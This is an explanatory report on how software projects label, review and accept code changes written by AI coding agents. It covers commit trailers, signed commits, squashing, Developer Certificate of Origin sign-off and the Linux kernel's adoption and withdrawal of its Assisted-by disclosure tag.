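# Labelling and reviewing code changes written by AI agents

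## How a code change is accepted, and what agents altered

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits code with little step-by-step direction from a person. An agent-written change is a change to a program in which an agent produced most of the code, whoever submitted it. Such changes are already the norm at some companies. Wang and two colleagues report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude models write about 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. A project that receives agent-written changes has to decide how to label them, which of them a person must read, and who may let them into the product. Software teams developed most of the process for doing this before agents existed, for changes that colleagues typed by hand, and it is easiest to understand through a change of that kind.

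### One bug fix, from edit to revert

Suppose a public library's website emails borrowers when a book is overdue, and borrowers complain that the email arrives on the due date, a day too soon. The program treats a loan as overdue when today's date is the due date or later (`today >= due`). Deleting one character fixes this, so that a loan counts as overdue only after the due date (`today > due`).

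The library's developers keep the program in a repository, which holds all the project's files and their revision history. The developer who takes on the complaint first makes a branch, which GitHub, a widely used site for hosting repositories, defines as a parallel version of the repository. Her changes there don't affect the main version. She deletes the character and saves her work as a commit, a recorded change to one or more files. Each commit has a unique ID and includes the author's name, the time and usually a short message about what the change does. The lines that a change adds and removes are its diff, which in this case consists of one line removed and one line added.

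She then opens a pull request, a proposal to add her change to the shared codebase. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the proposal has its own page, which shows the discussion, commits, check results and diff, along with a box listing anything still blocking the merge.

A check is an automated test, build or scan that runs on a proposed change and reports pass or fail. Continuous integration, or CI, is the practice of running checks on every new commit. In the library's case, one check builds the program and another runs its tests, including a new one the developer wrote to confirm that a book due today produces no overdue email. If a project makes a check "required", a change cannot enter a protected branch until that check passes, according to GitHub's *About status checks*.

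Meanwhile, a colleague reads the diff in a step called code review. The reviewer comments on particular lines and either approves the change or asks for revisions. A project can require at least one approval. If part of the code has a designated owner, GitHub automatically requests a review from that person.

Once the checks pass and the change is approved, the developer merges it into the main version. Borrowers notice nothing until the release, when the team packages the main version and puts it into use. Large companies release in stages. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook, begins with a small trial deployment (a "canary") and then releases the new version step by step, while engineers watch the logs and stand ready to roll it back.

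A week later the library receives a different complaint, that the reminders its website sends on the day a book is due now go out a day late, when the fine has already begun. The reminder code selects loans using the same comparison that the developer changed, and no test covered the reminders. The team therefore reverts the change, which means undoing it after merging. On GitHub a revert is a new pull request with one commit that cancels the earlier merge, so the history keeps both the mistake and its removal. The revert also brings back the premature overdue emails, so somebody has to write a better fix.

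### Passing, accepting and answering for a change

The library's maintainers had to settle three easily confused questions about this change: whether the checks passed, whether someone accepted it, and who would be responsible for it afterwards.

The checks correctly passed because the program did what the tests required. This shows only how the program behaved in the situations somebody had thought to test. Acceptance is a separate decision that the change may be merged. A person usually makes it, but it can also follow from a rule people set in advance, as with the low-risk changes that Meta's automated review system merges without a human reader. GitHub also separates passing from acceptance, so a project can require checks, approvals or both.

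Responsibility is harder to locate, because the pull-request page has no box for it. Git, the program underneath GitHub, has a "blame" feature that shows the author and date of the last change to each line of a file, so the library's team can find a name within seconds. The named author can normally explain a line they typed themselves, but may never have read one that an agent wrote. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers who had reviewed such code. One recalled asking authors about their choices and hearing "AI just did this and I left it like that." Some projects try to address this with a sign-off line, in which a named person vouches for the change.

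Agents also make it more tempting to treat a pass as an acceptance, because an agent can run the checks itself and keep editing until they succeed. Meta's code-editing agent, RACER, does this, trying again after build, test or static-analysis errors (static analysis looks for faults in code without running it). By the time a person sees such a change, it can be expected to have passed its checks, whether or not it is a good idea. From here on, "candidate" means a change that has passed its checks but has not yet been accepted. The library's one-character fix was a candidate because it passed every test the team had, but accepting it was a mistake.

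### The two jobs of code review

According to Wang, code review finds faults before they reach users and spreads knowledge of the code among the people who work on it.

IBM and Google came to code review in different ways. *The End of Code Review*, a 2026 paper whose thesis is that coding agents supersede human inspection, begins its history with Fagan's account of code inspections at IBM in 1976. The paper describes a formal procedure that ran from planning to follow-up and could take up to three percent of a project's total effort. Google adopted code review to share knowledge. According to *Code Review at Google* (Söderberg, 2020), its code was turning from research prototypes into a production system, and future engineers would have to be able to read it. The company later found that review also brought consistent style, proper tests and security oversight.

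Studies have for some time cast doubt on how well code review finds defects. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) drew on interviews, surveys and hundreds of classified review comments at Microsoft. People gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than expected. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites another Microsoft study, by Czerwonka and colleagues, in which only 15 percent of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. *The End of Code Review* cites the same study for a stronger conclusion, that reviews at Microsoft did not catch deep logic errors.

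That conclusion seems stronger than the 15 percent figure supports, because a share of comments is a poor measure of their value. If the library's reviewer had made ten remarks, nine about spelling and the tenth about the reminder email, the tenth would have made the review worthwhile. Some of the benefit never appears in comments, because authors take more care when they know a colleague will look, a point Adams and colleagues make about Meta. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) also note that older studies of project histories link participation in review with later software quality.

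The two jobs are also connected. A reviewer could have caught the library's mistake only by knowing that the reminder used the same comparison, and people learn such things largely by reading one another's changes. An automated reviewer can take over some of the fault-finding, but the team still needs to know the code. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues had built a review agent but was reluctant to let it run unattended, because review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

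### What agents altered

The most obvious effect of agents is on the size and number of code changes. Meta calls a whole proposed change a "diff" and merging it "landing". Adams and colleagues report that over one year at Meta, the number of significant lines per human-landed diff rose by 105.9 percent, and the number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51 percent. They attribute more than 80 percent of the growth in diffs per developer to agents, which implies that the number would have grown by about 10 percent at most without them.

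If the increases in the size and number of diffs applied to the same set of diffs, each developer would be sending out roughly three times as many lines a month as a year before (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). This is a rough estimate because the size figure covers only diffs that people landed, so the two sets of diffs may not match exactly.

Over the same year, the share of Meta's diffs that received a review within 24 hours fell. Adams and colleagues do not say how far, though that figure would show most directly how much review has lagged behind code writing. They report that some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Their paper uses the backlog to justify the automated review system it presents, so readers may want to allow for possible bias, but the counts of lines and diffs are clear regardless.

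The rise was steeper at Anthropic. The company merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September, according to its post about its source control, the software that stores and merges its code (Anthropic, 2026). The September figure looks like a single-day peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart of daily merges in its main repository, which shows about 1,000 on a weekday in January, about 17,000 in early September, and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. Growth from the May average to the ordinary level of early September was closer to sevenfold than twelvefold. A team could not hire reviewers fast enough to keep up with even sevenfold growth in four months.

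These are counts of changes, and they leave open what happened to the reading. Newman and colleagues put that question to 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56 percent said that keeping up with reviews had become more difficult and 22 percent that it had become easier. The same group compared particular troubles then and now:

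| Since AI-assisted coding began | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |

Only about 9 percent of the people invited took part, and developers who are struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond. The figures also reflect respondents' impressions of change over time rather than measurements. But the complaint about size matches what Meta measured.

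Respondents gave mixed answers about whether review still spreads knowledge. Reviewing felt less like mentoring to 62 percent, while 19 percent disagreed. Respondents split almost evenly on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up an understanding of the codebase, with 43 percent agreeing and 38 percent disagreeing.

Of all respondents, 82 percent had used AI for code review, and large majorities said it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest this is probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it.

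In the public GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the rate for human-written changes. However, for 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written ones. That developer can be counted as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author approving their own, and Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agent-written changes appear more or less independently reviewed than human-written ones.

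Teams can add machines when there is more code to build and test. Anthropic found that its source control, builds and CI had become the bottleneck, and a team of seven replaced the source-control system in five months. Nobody has found a comparable way to give people more time to read code. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. To absorb growth like Meta's in those hours, people would have to read faster, read less of each change or leave some changes unread. Reviewers used to save time by reading a colleague's code lightly if it usually ran, and a newcomer's closely. One interviewee said that this no longer helps, because reviewers can't tell how far a colleague engaged with the agent's output and so have to treat every change as if an intern had written it.

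## How to label a change an agent wrote

A label on a change records that an AI system wrote some or all of it. A project can put the label in several places, such as the name of the submitting account or a cryptographic signature, and the best place depends on the label's purpose.

### What a label is for

The most immediate use of a label is to direct review. In July 2026, Linux kernel developers argued over a labelling rule they had adopted some months earlier. Burkov (2026), replying in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quotes two developers on why they wanted the label. Laurent Pinchart used it to decide how to review a patch (a change sent by email) and what priority to give it. Greg Kroah-Hartman did not care about statistics, but wanted a "signal" that someone was using a large language model (LLM). A label for this purpose has to reach the reviewer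 before the merge, but it doesn't have to be kept afterwards.

Tracing faults requires a label that lasts longer. If a team learns that one version of a model tends to mishandle dates, it will want to find and reread every merged change that version wrote, perhaps a year later. The label therefore has to name the model version and stay with the code.

Labels can also matter for copyright. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes US Copyright Office guidance that tells applicants to claim only the human-authored portions of a mixed work. LPAR, a blog hostile to AI in the kernel, argues that unlabelled agent code will make the kernel's open-source licence unenforceable in the United States. That claim goes well beyond the quoted guidance, which lets people claim their own contributions. LPAR also concedes that case law has not settled the question. A label would help in a dispute over authorship,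 but it usually covers a whole commit, while the copyright claim depends on which portions a person wrote.

A consistent label is enough to count the changes that agents wrote. In September 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, joked that AI was to blame for an unusually large test version of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the kernel already had a tag that could have shown whether it was.

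### Where to put it

A pull request often contains several commits, such as a first attempt and some corrections. Many projects squash them, merging them into a single new commit with a new message. Anything recorded only in the original commits can then disappear from the main history.

| Place | Who sees it | After squashing | Searching | Omitting or forging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account for the agent | Anyone reading the history | GitHub lists it as a co-author | By author name | Easy, since the author field is free text |
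| "Co-authored-by" or "Assisted-by" trailer | Anyone reading the full commit message | Depends on the project's settings | By text, in Git itself | Easy, with a setting or an edit |
| Pull-request label | Visitors to the pull-request page | Stays on the page, outside the history | On the hosting site only | Easy |
| Description or cover letter | Reviewers, at submission | Lost unless the project copies it into the commit | Poor, since wording varies | Easy |
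| Link to the agent's session | People with access to the log | Same as a trailer | The link, but not the log, in Git | Easy to omit; a reader with access can check it |
| Signed commit | Anyone, as a "Verified" badge | The agent's signature does not carry over | By signer, with the right keys | Hard to forge, easy to avoid |

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has its own account. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, Copilot is the author of its commits and the person who started the task is the co-author. Squashing the commits preserves this attribution because GitHub credits every commit author in the pull request as a co-author of the squashed commit, as it announced in *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019).

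An agent on a developer's own computer may commit under the developer's name unless someone configures it otherwise. This happened in the project behind *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which turned a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Early agent sessions used the host machine's Git credentials and left no trace of the agent. The project later added agent accounts, which made 464 commits, and co-author trailers, which mark another 324 commits under other accounts. A search for only one of these marks would miss many of the labelled commits, as well as the early unlabelled ones.

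Git does not verify the author's name. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) gives a few lines of configuration that make "Claude Code" the author of whatever the agent commits, and the same lines would work with any other name.

Trailers are the most common mark for some agents and almost absent for others. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) ran simple searches of GitHub on 20 October 2025. They found about 2.7 million matches for Claude Code's usual email address in commits, but only about 20,700 branches with its prefix. For Codex, OpenAI's agent, they found about 2.3 million pull-request labels and 2.1 million branches, but only 305 matches in commits. These counts are rough and may include false matches, but a project whose contributors use both agents has to search in more than one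 place or impose a single format.

GitHub's *Commit together with co-authors* introduced the "Co-authored-by" trailer for colleagues who had worked on a commit together, and each person named gets credit in their contribution graph. Some developers dislike giving a program that kind of credit. The "Assisted-by" trailer instead leaves authorship with the person. Crush, another coding agent, lets its users choose either trailer or none, according to the code change *feat(config): migrate deprecated co_authored_by*.

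A statement in ordinary prose can tell a reviewer more than a trailer can. In the Linux thread, Jeff Layton proposed putting the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches, because it leaves room for nuance and keeps tags out of the permanent record. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that a standard tag is easier to spot and to search for. Both had a point, because Layton was thinking mainly of the reviewer and Stoakes also of anyone searching later. (The kernel's developers have since decided to drop the tag requirement and ask for the information in the cover letter.)

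A link to the agent's session can show how the agent arrived at the code. Copilot's commits carry an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer, which GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes as a permanent link to the full logs. Anyone with access to the repository can read the log of a cloud session, and users can archive it but not delete it. Sessions on a developer's own machine are private unless the developer shares them, and the developer can delete them. Codex also puts links in its pull requests, but Robbes and colleagues found that these links required a login to OpenAI's servers. A team should check that somebody other than the author can open session links before relying on them for audits.

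Copilot also signs its commits cryptographically. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) says the resulting "Verified" badge gives confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. This is the hardest label to forge, but the lack of an agent's signature doesn't show that a person wrote the code. A developer can copy the agent's code into their own commit and sign it, and the badge will then identify the developer as the signer. Squashing also loses the agent's signature, because it creates a new commit that the agent never signed. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, recommend that the makers of agents record attribution in a form that survives squashing, such as signed metadata.

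For most teams, the practical choice is to include both a prose statement for the reviewer and a trailer that reaches the merged commit. The extra line takes little effort, and the two serve different readers.

### Why an agent may not sign off

A label records how code was made. A sign-off identifies who answers for it. In Linux and many other projects it is a trailer of its own, `Signed-off-by: Name <email>`, with which a contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, or DCO. Under the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, the contributor certifies at least one of the following:

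- (a) They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the stated open-source licence.
- (b) It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and they have the right to submit it with any modifications.
- (c) Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it to them directly, and they have not modified it.

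Under clause (d), they also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution, including their personal details, indefinitely.

The certificate covers only the code's origin. The signer doesn't promise that the code works, or even that they have read it. But for agent-written changes, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, which appeared with Linux 7.0, requires the person submitting the change to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. Agents "MUST NOT" add a sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. Levin (2025) proposed this text in the patch *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, and also added a note to the kernel's README file telling any AI assistant to read the rules before contributing.

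An agent can't certify a patch because each clause of the certificate is a first-person statement about someone's rights, and an agent has no rights in the code to assert. If an agent's sign-off counted, the person who forwarded its patch could use clause (c) to claim they had only passed on another contributor's certified work, and nobody could be held responsible. The person therefore has to rely on clause (a) or (b).

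Neither clause fits perfectly. Someone who typed a one-sentence request and submitted the result may wonder whether they created the code "in part". The kernel's guidance doesn't say which clause applies, but it is clear about who takes responsibility.

### The kernel's trailer and its variants

The format in Linux 7.0's guidance was:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

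The square brackets mean that the tools are optional, and contributors do not type the brackets. The guidance uses "tools" to mean specialised analysis programs and excludes basic ones such as editors. In its example, `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, the tools are coccinelle and sparse.

In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed replacing the agent and model with a single word:

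```
Assisted-by: LLM
```

In a patch that Corbet (2026) circulated as *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner argued that naming models gave companies free advertising and provided little or no useful information. In a message that Chehab (2026) quotes, Theodore Ts'o added that some developers use unreleased products whose names may not be public.

Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the model had done:

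```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

Here contributors do type the brackets, and "codegen" is short for code generation. In a reply to Corbet's patch, Ryabitsev (2026) also gave a form for use with other tools: `Assisted-by: LLM [triage, tests], coccinelle`. Ryabitsev found it easy to teach an agent to write these notes, and suggested putting the instruction in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents. Brackets mean different things in the two conventions, so a program that reads the trailers has to be set up for the one a project follows.

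Brauner's objection is strongest for a project that wants labels only to guide review, because a reviewer can do little with a version number. A team that wants to trace faults needs the version, and can combine the two formats by naming the model and then what it was used for.

### A labelled fix for the library

The library still needs a fix for its premature overdue emails, since reverting the first one brought them back. Suppose the developer, Ana Ruiz, works out that the overdue email and the reminder share a comparison, and asks an agent to separate them. Her commit message might read:

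```
Separate the overdue email from the due-date reminder

The overdue email and the reminder both selected loans with "today >= due", so the overdue email went out a day early. An earlier fix changed the comparison for both and made the reminder a day late. The overdue email should use "today > due", and the reminder should use "today == due". Tests for each should cover the due date and the day after.

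Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-5.5 [codegen, tests]
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana.ruiz@library.example>
```

The trailer omits "design" because splitting the comparison was her idea. The pull-request description has room for what the trailer leaves out:

```
Borrowers should get a reminder on the due date and an overdue email
the day after. Until now one comparison controlled both.

AI use: I found the cause and decided to split the comparison. Claude
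Code wrote the code and the four tests. I read every line and
corrected one test that had its two dates swapped.

Please check: if the nightly email job fails on a due date, the
reminders for that date never go out. Is that acceptable?

Session log: (link, open to the whole library team)

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-5.5 [codegen, tests]
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana.ruiz@library.example>
```

The description repeats the trailers in case the library squashes. According to GitHub's *New options for controlling the default commit message* (2022), a squashed pull request with a single commit keeps that commit's title and message by default, so Ruiz's trailers survive. If a reviewer asks for a correction and she adds a second commit, the default becomes the pull request's title and number and a list of commits. Her trailers may then no longer be at the end of the message, where Git reads trailers.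 A project can avoid this by choosing the option that uses the pull request's title and description, which copies her trailers into the merged commit.

This command then lists every commit on the current branch that has the label:

```
git log -i --oneline --grep='^Assisted-by:'
```

The `--grep` option searches commit messages, `^` restricts the match to the start of a line, and `--oneline` prints each commit's short ID and title. The `-i` option ignores capitals. Capitals matter more for "Co-authored-by", which some agents write as "Co-Authored-By". *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched without regard to case for that reason. A project that accepts both trailers can use a longer pattern, with the agents' names added so that it skips human co-authors:

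```
git log -i -E --oneline \
  --grep='^(assisted-by:|co-authored-by:.*(claude|codex|copilot))'
```

Commits an agent made under its own account need a separate search, such as `git log --author=Copilot`, because a single command with both conditions would return only the commits that meet both.

### How much help needs a label

Ruiz's fix is an easy case because the agent wrote all the code. Burkov asked the kernel's developers where the line should fall, and listed seven levels of help:

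1. An LLM wrote the whole patch from one request.
2. An LLM wrote the patch and the developer carefully reviewed every line.
3. The developer explored designs with an LLM, then wrote the patch by hand.
4. An LLM helped to debug or reproduce a problem, and the developer wrote the fix.
5. An LLM reviewed a patch that the developer had written.
6. The developer used an LLM to research some existing code.
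7. The developer learned something from the AI summary above a web search.

Burkov labelled patches at levels 1 and 2. Burkov thought that labelling levels 3 to 5 as well would make almost every patch "assisted" and the label meaningless. Burkov hoped most people would agree that levels 6 and 7 need no tag.

The list leaves out autocomplete, in which a tool suggests the next few lines as a developer types. It makes sense to exempt it because the developer accepts the code a little at a time and so has at least seen it, which may not be true of an agent's work. Nobody could check whether developers had labelled it, because autocomplete leaves no trace in a repository, as Robbes and colleagues note.

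People can use the exemption to hide how much they relied on AI. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no agent signature, and the available evidence didn't show who was right.

A function drafted by an agent falls between autocomplete and a change written entirely by an agent. If an agent writes a forty-line function and the developer writes the other two hundred lines, the change is not mostly agent-written, but a reviewer would still want to know about the function. A sensible rule is to label any change that contains a block of agent-written code, and to identify the block in the description. The rule should apply however carefully the developer read the code, because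 the reviewer can't tell how carefully they read it.

Ryabitsev's format makes the threshold less critical, because `[triage]` and `[codegen]` can share a trailer without being confused. A project could then ask for labels down to Burkov's level 4 or 5. But a search for "Assisted-by" would also return patches that people had written by hand, so anyone counting agent-written changes would have to look for "codegen".

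### How labels fail

People remove the labels, sometimes on principle. Corbet reported that at least one kernel maintainer was stripping Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter "LLM" form would be enough to end the practice. Contributors can also stop their tools from adding labels. Claude Code adds a co-author trailer by default, but one line in its settings turns this off, as VelvetShark's *TIL* explains. Codex has a similar setting, which an empty string disables, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*.

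Claude Code reads a settings file from the repository, so a team can commit one that specifies the trailer it wants. Developers can still keep their own private settings, so the file sets a helpful default but doesn't guarantee that trailer.

The project's own tools may reject the label. In March 2026, replying to Levin's patch, Van Assche (2026) ran the kernel's format checker, checkpatch, on a commit whose trailer, `Assisted-by: Gemini:gemini-3.1-pro`, followed the new rule. Checkpatch warned of a "non-standard signature" and reported an error because it did not recognise `Gemini:gemini-3.1-pro` as an email address. A project that introduces a trailer should update its checks in the same change.

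Squashing can accidentally remove a label. The user request *Include Co-authored-by lines from MR commits in squash commit message* describes how this happens on GitLab, another hosting site. GitLab can list the original commits' authors as co-authors of the squashed commit, but it does not copy co-author lines from the original messages, where agents such as Claude Code put their names. On GitHub, a project that uses only the pull request's title for squashed commits loses everything in the message body.

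Tools can also add false labels. In March 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, gained a setting, initially off, that adds Copilot as a co-author when AI has generated code. It's FOSS reported that a product manager proposed changing the default to the broadest option in April, and that a colleague merged the change on 16 April without a release note. A project at 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards, later found that VS Code had mistakenly added a Copilot line to one of its commits, and opened an issue, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, to remove it. Correcting such a label is awkward because editing a commit's message changes its ID and the ID of every commit built on it.

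Software that recognises agent code from its style can't make up for missing labels. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects, removed the agents' signatures and trained detectors to pick out the agents' commits. Agents had made 5.9 percent of the commits in the test. When the best detector flagged a commit, it was right about a third of the time, although some of the apparent false alarms may have been agent commits that nobody had labelled. The detectors relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of its message. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10, a difference that a user could remove with one instruction to the agent. When a detector was trained and its threshold set using only other agents' commits, it caught 0.5 percent of Claude Code's.

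If maintainers need to know which commits an agent wrote, Horikawa and colleagues advise them to require disclosure, for example with a trailer that continuous integration checks. The check can't establish whether the trailer is true, but it can require contributors to state whether an agent took part. If only agent-written changes carry a trailer, a missing trailer may mean that no agent took part, or that a setting or a squash removed it. Requiring `AI-assistance: none` on all other changes removes that ambiguity, and a contributor who wants to hide an agent's work then has to make a false statement under their own name. The check should read whichever text will become the merged commit's message, because a trailer that exists only on the branch may not reach the main history.

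## Whether to require disclosure

A project can use continuous integration to make every contributor state whether an agent took part, but it still has to decide whether to require that statement. The Linux kernel's developers adopted a disclosure rule for AI-assisted patches, but many contributors ignored it, and the developers agreed within a year to withdraw it. They argued about it in public for most of that time.

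### How the kernel adopted a rule and dropped it

The idea of a tag took shape in July 2025. In a message to the mailing list that November, Torvalds argued that the rule should treat AI like any other tool. Kernel developers had long made bulk edits with programs such as Coccinelle, and he wanted contributors to say when they had used any tool to help make a patch and explain how they had used it.

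The Maintainers Summit, a yearly invitation-only meeting of about 30 kernel developers, discussed the question in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the meeting agreed that a human must be responsible for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to put this in writing but did not commit to enforcing it.

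The resulting kernel documentation shipped with Linux 7.0. It used "should" for the Assisted-by tag but "MUST NOT" for agents signing off. The only reason it gave for the tag was to track the changing role of AI in kernel development. A patch to the general guide for contributors, *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, was firmer, warning that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

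In July 2026 two developers tried to cut the rule back. Brauner proposed the shorter `Assisted-by: LLM`, but said it would be better to drop disclosure requirements completely. Layton then posted a patch to delete the requirement, arguing that not everyone followed it, that the tags advertised proprietary LLM companies, and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information. Kroah-Hartman asked Layton not to do this, saying the tag was already useful for many patches and would become more so. Another developer agreed, calling the tags "proactively useful, even if flawed". On 7 July, in a message that Brauner later quoted, Corbet still had the shorter version ready and offered to apply it "if that's truly the consensus".

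By the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, the tag had lost most of its support. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which draws on a report by the Linux news site LWN, describes the discussion. Corbet said the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it, and Brauner saw no point in keeping the tag. Shuah Khan disagreed because she had found it useful, but the meeting agreed to withdraw it, and Levin posted a patch to do so the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman had changed sides by then and supported the removal.

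News sites disagreed about how final the change was. On 17 October, Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) presented it as already in force. A day earlier, Linuxiac had warned that nobody had yet merged Levin's revised patch, although several prominent maintainers backed it.

Slashdot's headline also left out half of the decision. The passage of LWN's report that LPAR reproduces says the tag requirement will go, but that "maintainers still want to know about how a patch was created". Attendees at the meeting suggested putting that information in the cover letter. Contributors remain responsible for everything they submit, and the kernel's separate guidance on tool-generated content is unchanged.

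The documentation for Linux 7.1 still asks for the tag, so contributors who consult it will find the old rule. Levin's patch also removes the tag from the format checker, checkpatch, so anyone who keeps adding it may get the same warnings Van Assche saw in March.

### How many contributors complied

Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5 percent of the total. For Linux 7.3, up to its seventh test version, LWN counted 1,884 of 18,533, or about 10 percent. *AI in Linux* (DeVault, 2026) had found just over 1,200 tagged commits from September 2025 to late July 2026. The 7.3 cycle alone produced more than that, and the developers gave up on the tag while its use was still rising. The rise could mean that more people were complying, more were using AI, or both.

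Nobody knows how many patches should have had the tag. At the Prague meeting Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now use LLMs. Comparing this with the 10 percent doesn't show what share of AI-assisted patches were labelled, because Airlie was guessing about people and the tag marks patches. A developer who uses an LLM only to research existing code counts towards Airlie's 90 percent but, according to Burkov, has nothing to label. The rule also exempted trivial uses of tools, and a maintainer who tidied up a generated patch by hand did not have to mention it, as The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* points out.

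According to Linux Stans, some people left the tag out because they had never read the rule, while others knew the rule but omitted the tag anyway, partly because they feared a backlash against LLM users. Torvalds thought that many were ashamed to admit using the tools, and worried that a compulsory tag might scare people away from the tools.

Few maintainers were asking contributors about AI use, either, and the kernel's rule was one that its own author had not promised to enforce. This limits what other projects can learn from the kernel's low numbers. A team could expect a much higher response if its pull-request form required an answer about AI use and its reviewers sent back forms that left it blank, though it would still have to take the answers on trust.

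### The case for a permanent record

When Brauner asked why the kernel needed to know which model a contributor had used, Corbet recalled two reasons from earlier discussions. If a court ruling on copyright went against a particular model, the project could identify the commits that might be affected. If a model turned out to be prone to a certain type of security fault, the project could find the code it had written. Corbet would not guess whether either use would prove valuable. Both require the model's name, so Brauner's shorter tag would have prevented them.

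Missing labels matter much more when disclosure is used for copyright than when it is used for security. Suppose 40 percent of the changes in Linux 7.3, or about 7,400, really needed the tag. The 1,884 labelled changes would then be about a quarter of them. If somebody discovers that a certain model writes code that doesn't check the length of its input, a list of a quarter of its patches is still useful, because developers can fix the faults they find there and learn what to look for elsewhere. After an adverse copyright ruling, removing the labelled changes would leave three quarters of the affected code in place, and the project would have no way to show which of its remaining code was clean.

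Labelled patches are also unlikely to be typical of AI-assisted patches. People who follow the disclosure rules probably check their patches more carefully too, so labelled patches may have a lower fault rate than unlabelled AI-assisted ones. A low fault rate among labelled patches therefore may not mean that a model is safe.

LPAR objects that without the tag, nobody will readily be able to tell whether LLM-generated code introduced a defect. This is partly right. The mailing list's public archive keeps the cover letters, so the information survives. But an investigator would have to match each commit to its email and read what the contributor wrote, since there is no standard phrase to search for. An investigator could manage this for one suspicious commit, but it would be impractical for eighteen thousand.

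### Advertising and clutter

A project that doesn't need the model's name can address the complaint that tags advertise AI companies by leaving the name out. If the project does need the name, the complaint is a matter of taste. Version numbers in a commit log lead few people to buy subscriptions, but a maintainer who sees them every day may still dislike them.

Brauner had a better argument about clutter. In a message that Pinchart quotes, Brauner reasoned that if the information mostly helps during review, it does not belong in the permanent history. Pinchart agreed that the trailer had little value but still wanted contributors to supply the information elsewhere. In a series of patches, it can go in the cover letter. A single patch has no cover letter, but contributors can put a note below the line of three dashes in the email. Reviewers can read it there, and Git leaves it out of the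 history when a maintainer applies the patch.

Moving the note can also make it more useful. Hildenbrand, another kernel developer, complained of learning almost nothing from the tag, because a missing tag didn't rule out LLM use and a tag didn't show how the contributor had used the LLM. Hildenbrand wanted to know whether the LLM had translated the commit message, generated some test cases or written everything for a contributor who had "no clue" what the patch did. Hildenbrand thought that when a developer had told the LLM exactly what to type, a tag was about as helpful as one naming the text editor.

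### A rule that nobody can enforce

In a message that Pinchart quotes, Vlastimil Babka made the most damaging objection to compulsory disclosure. If a maintainer confronts someone about a missing tag, that person can deny using an LLM, and there is no definite proof either way. Babka believed this had already happened in the memory-management part of the kernel. The rule then penalises the people who disclose, so they stop disclosing.

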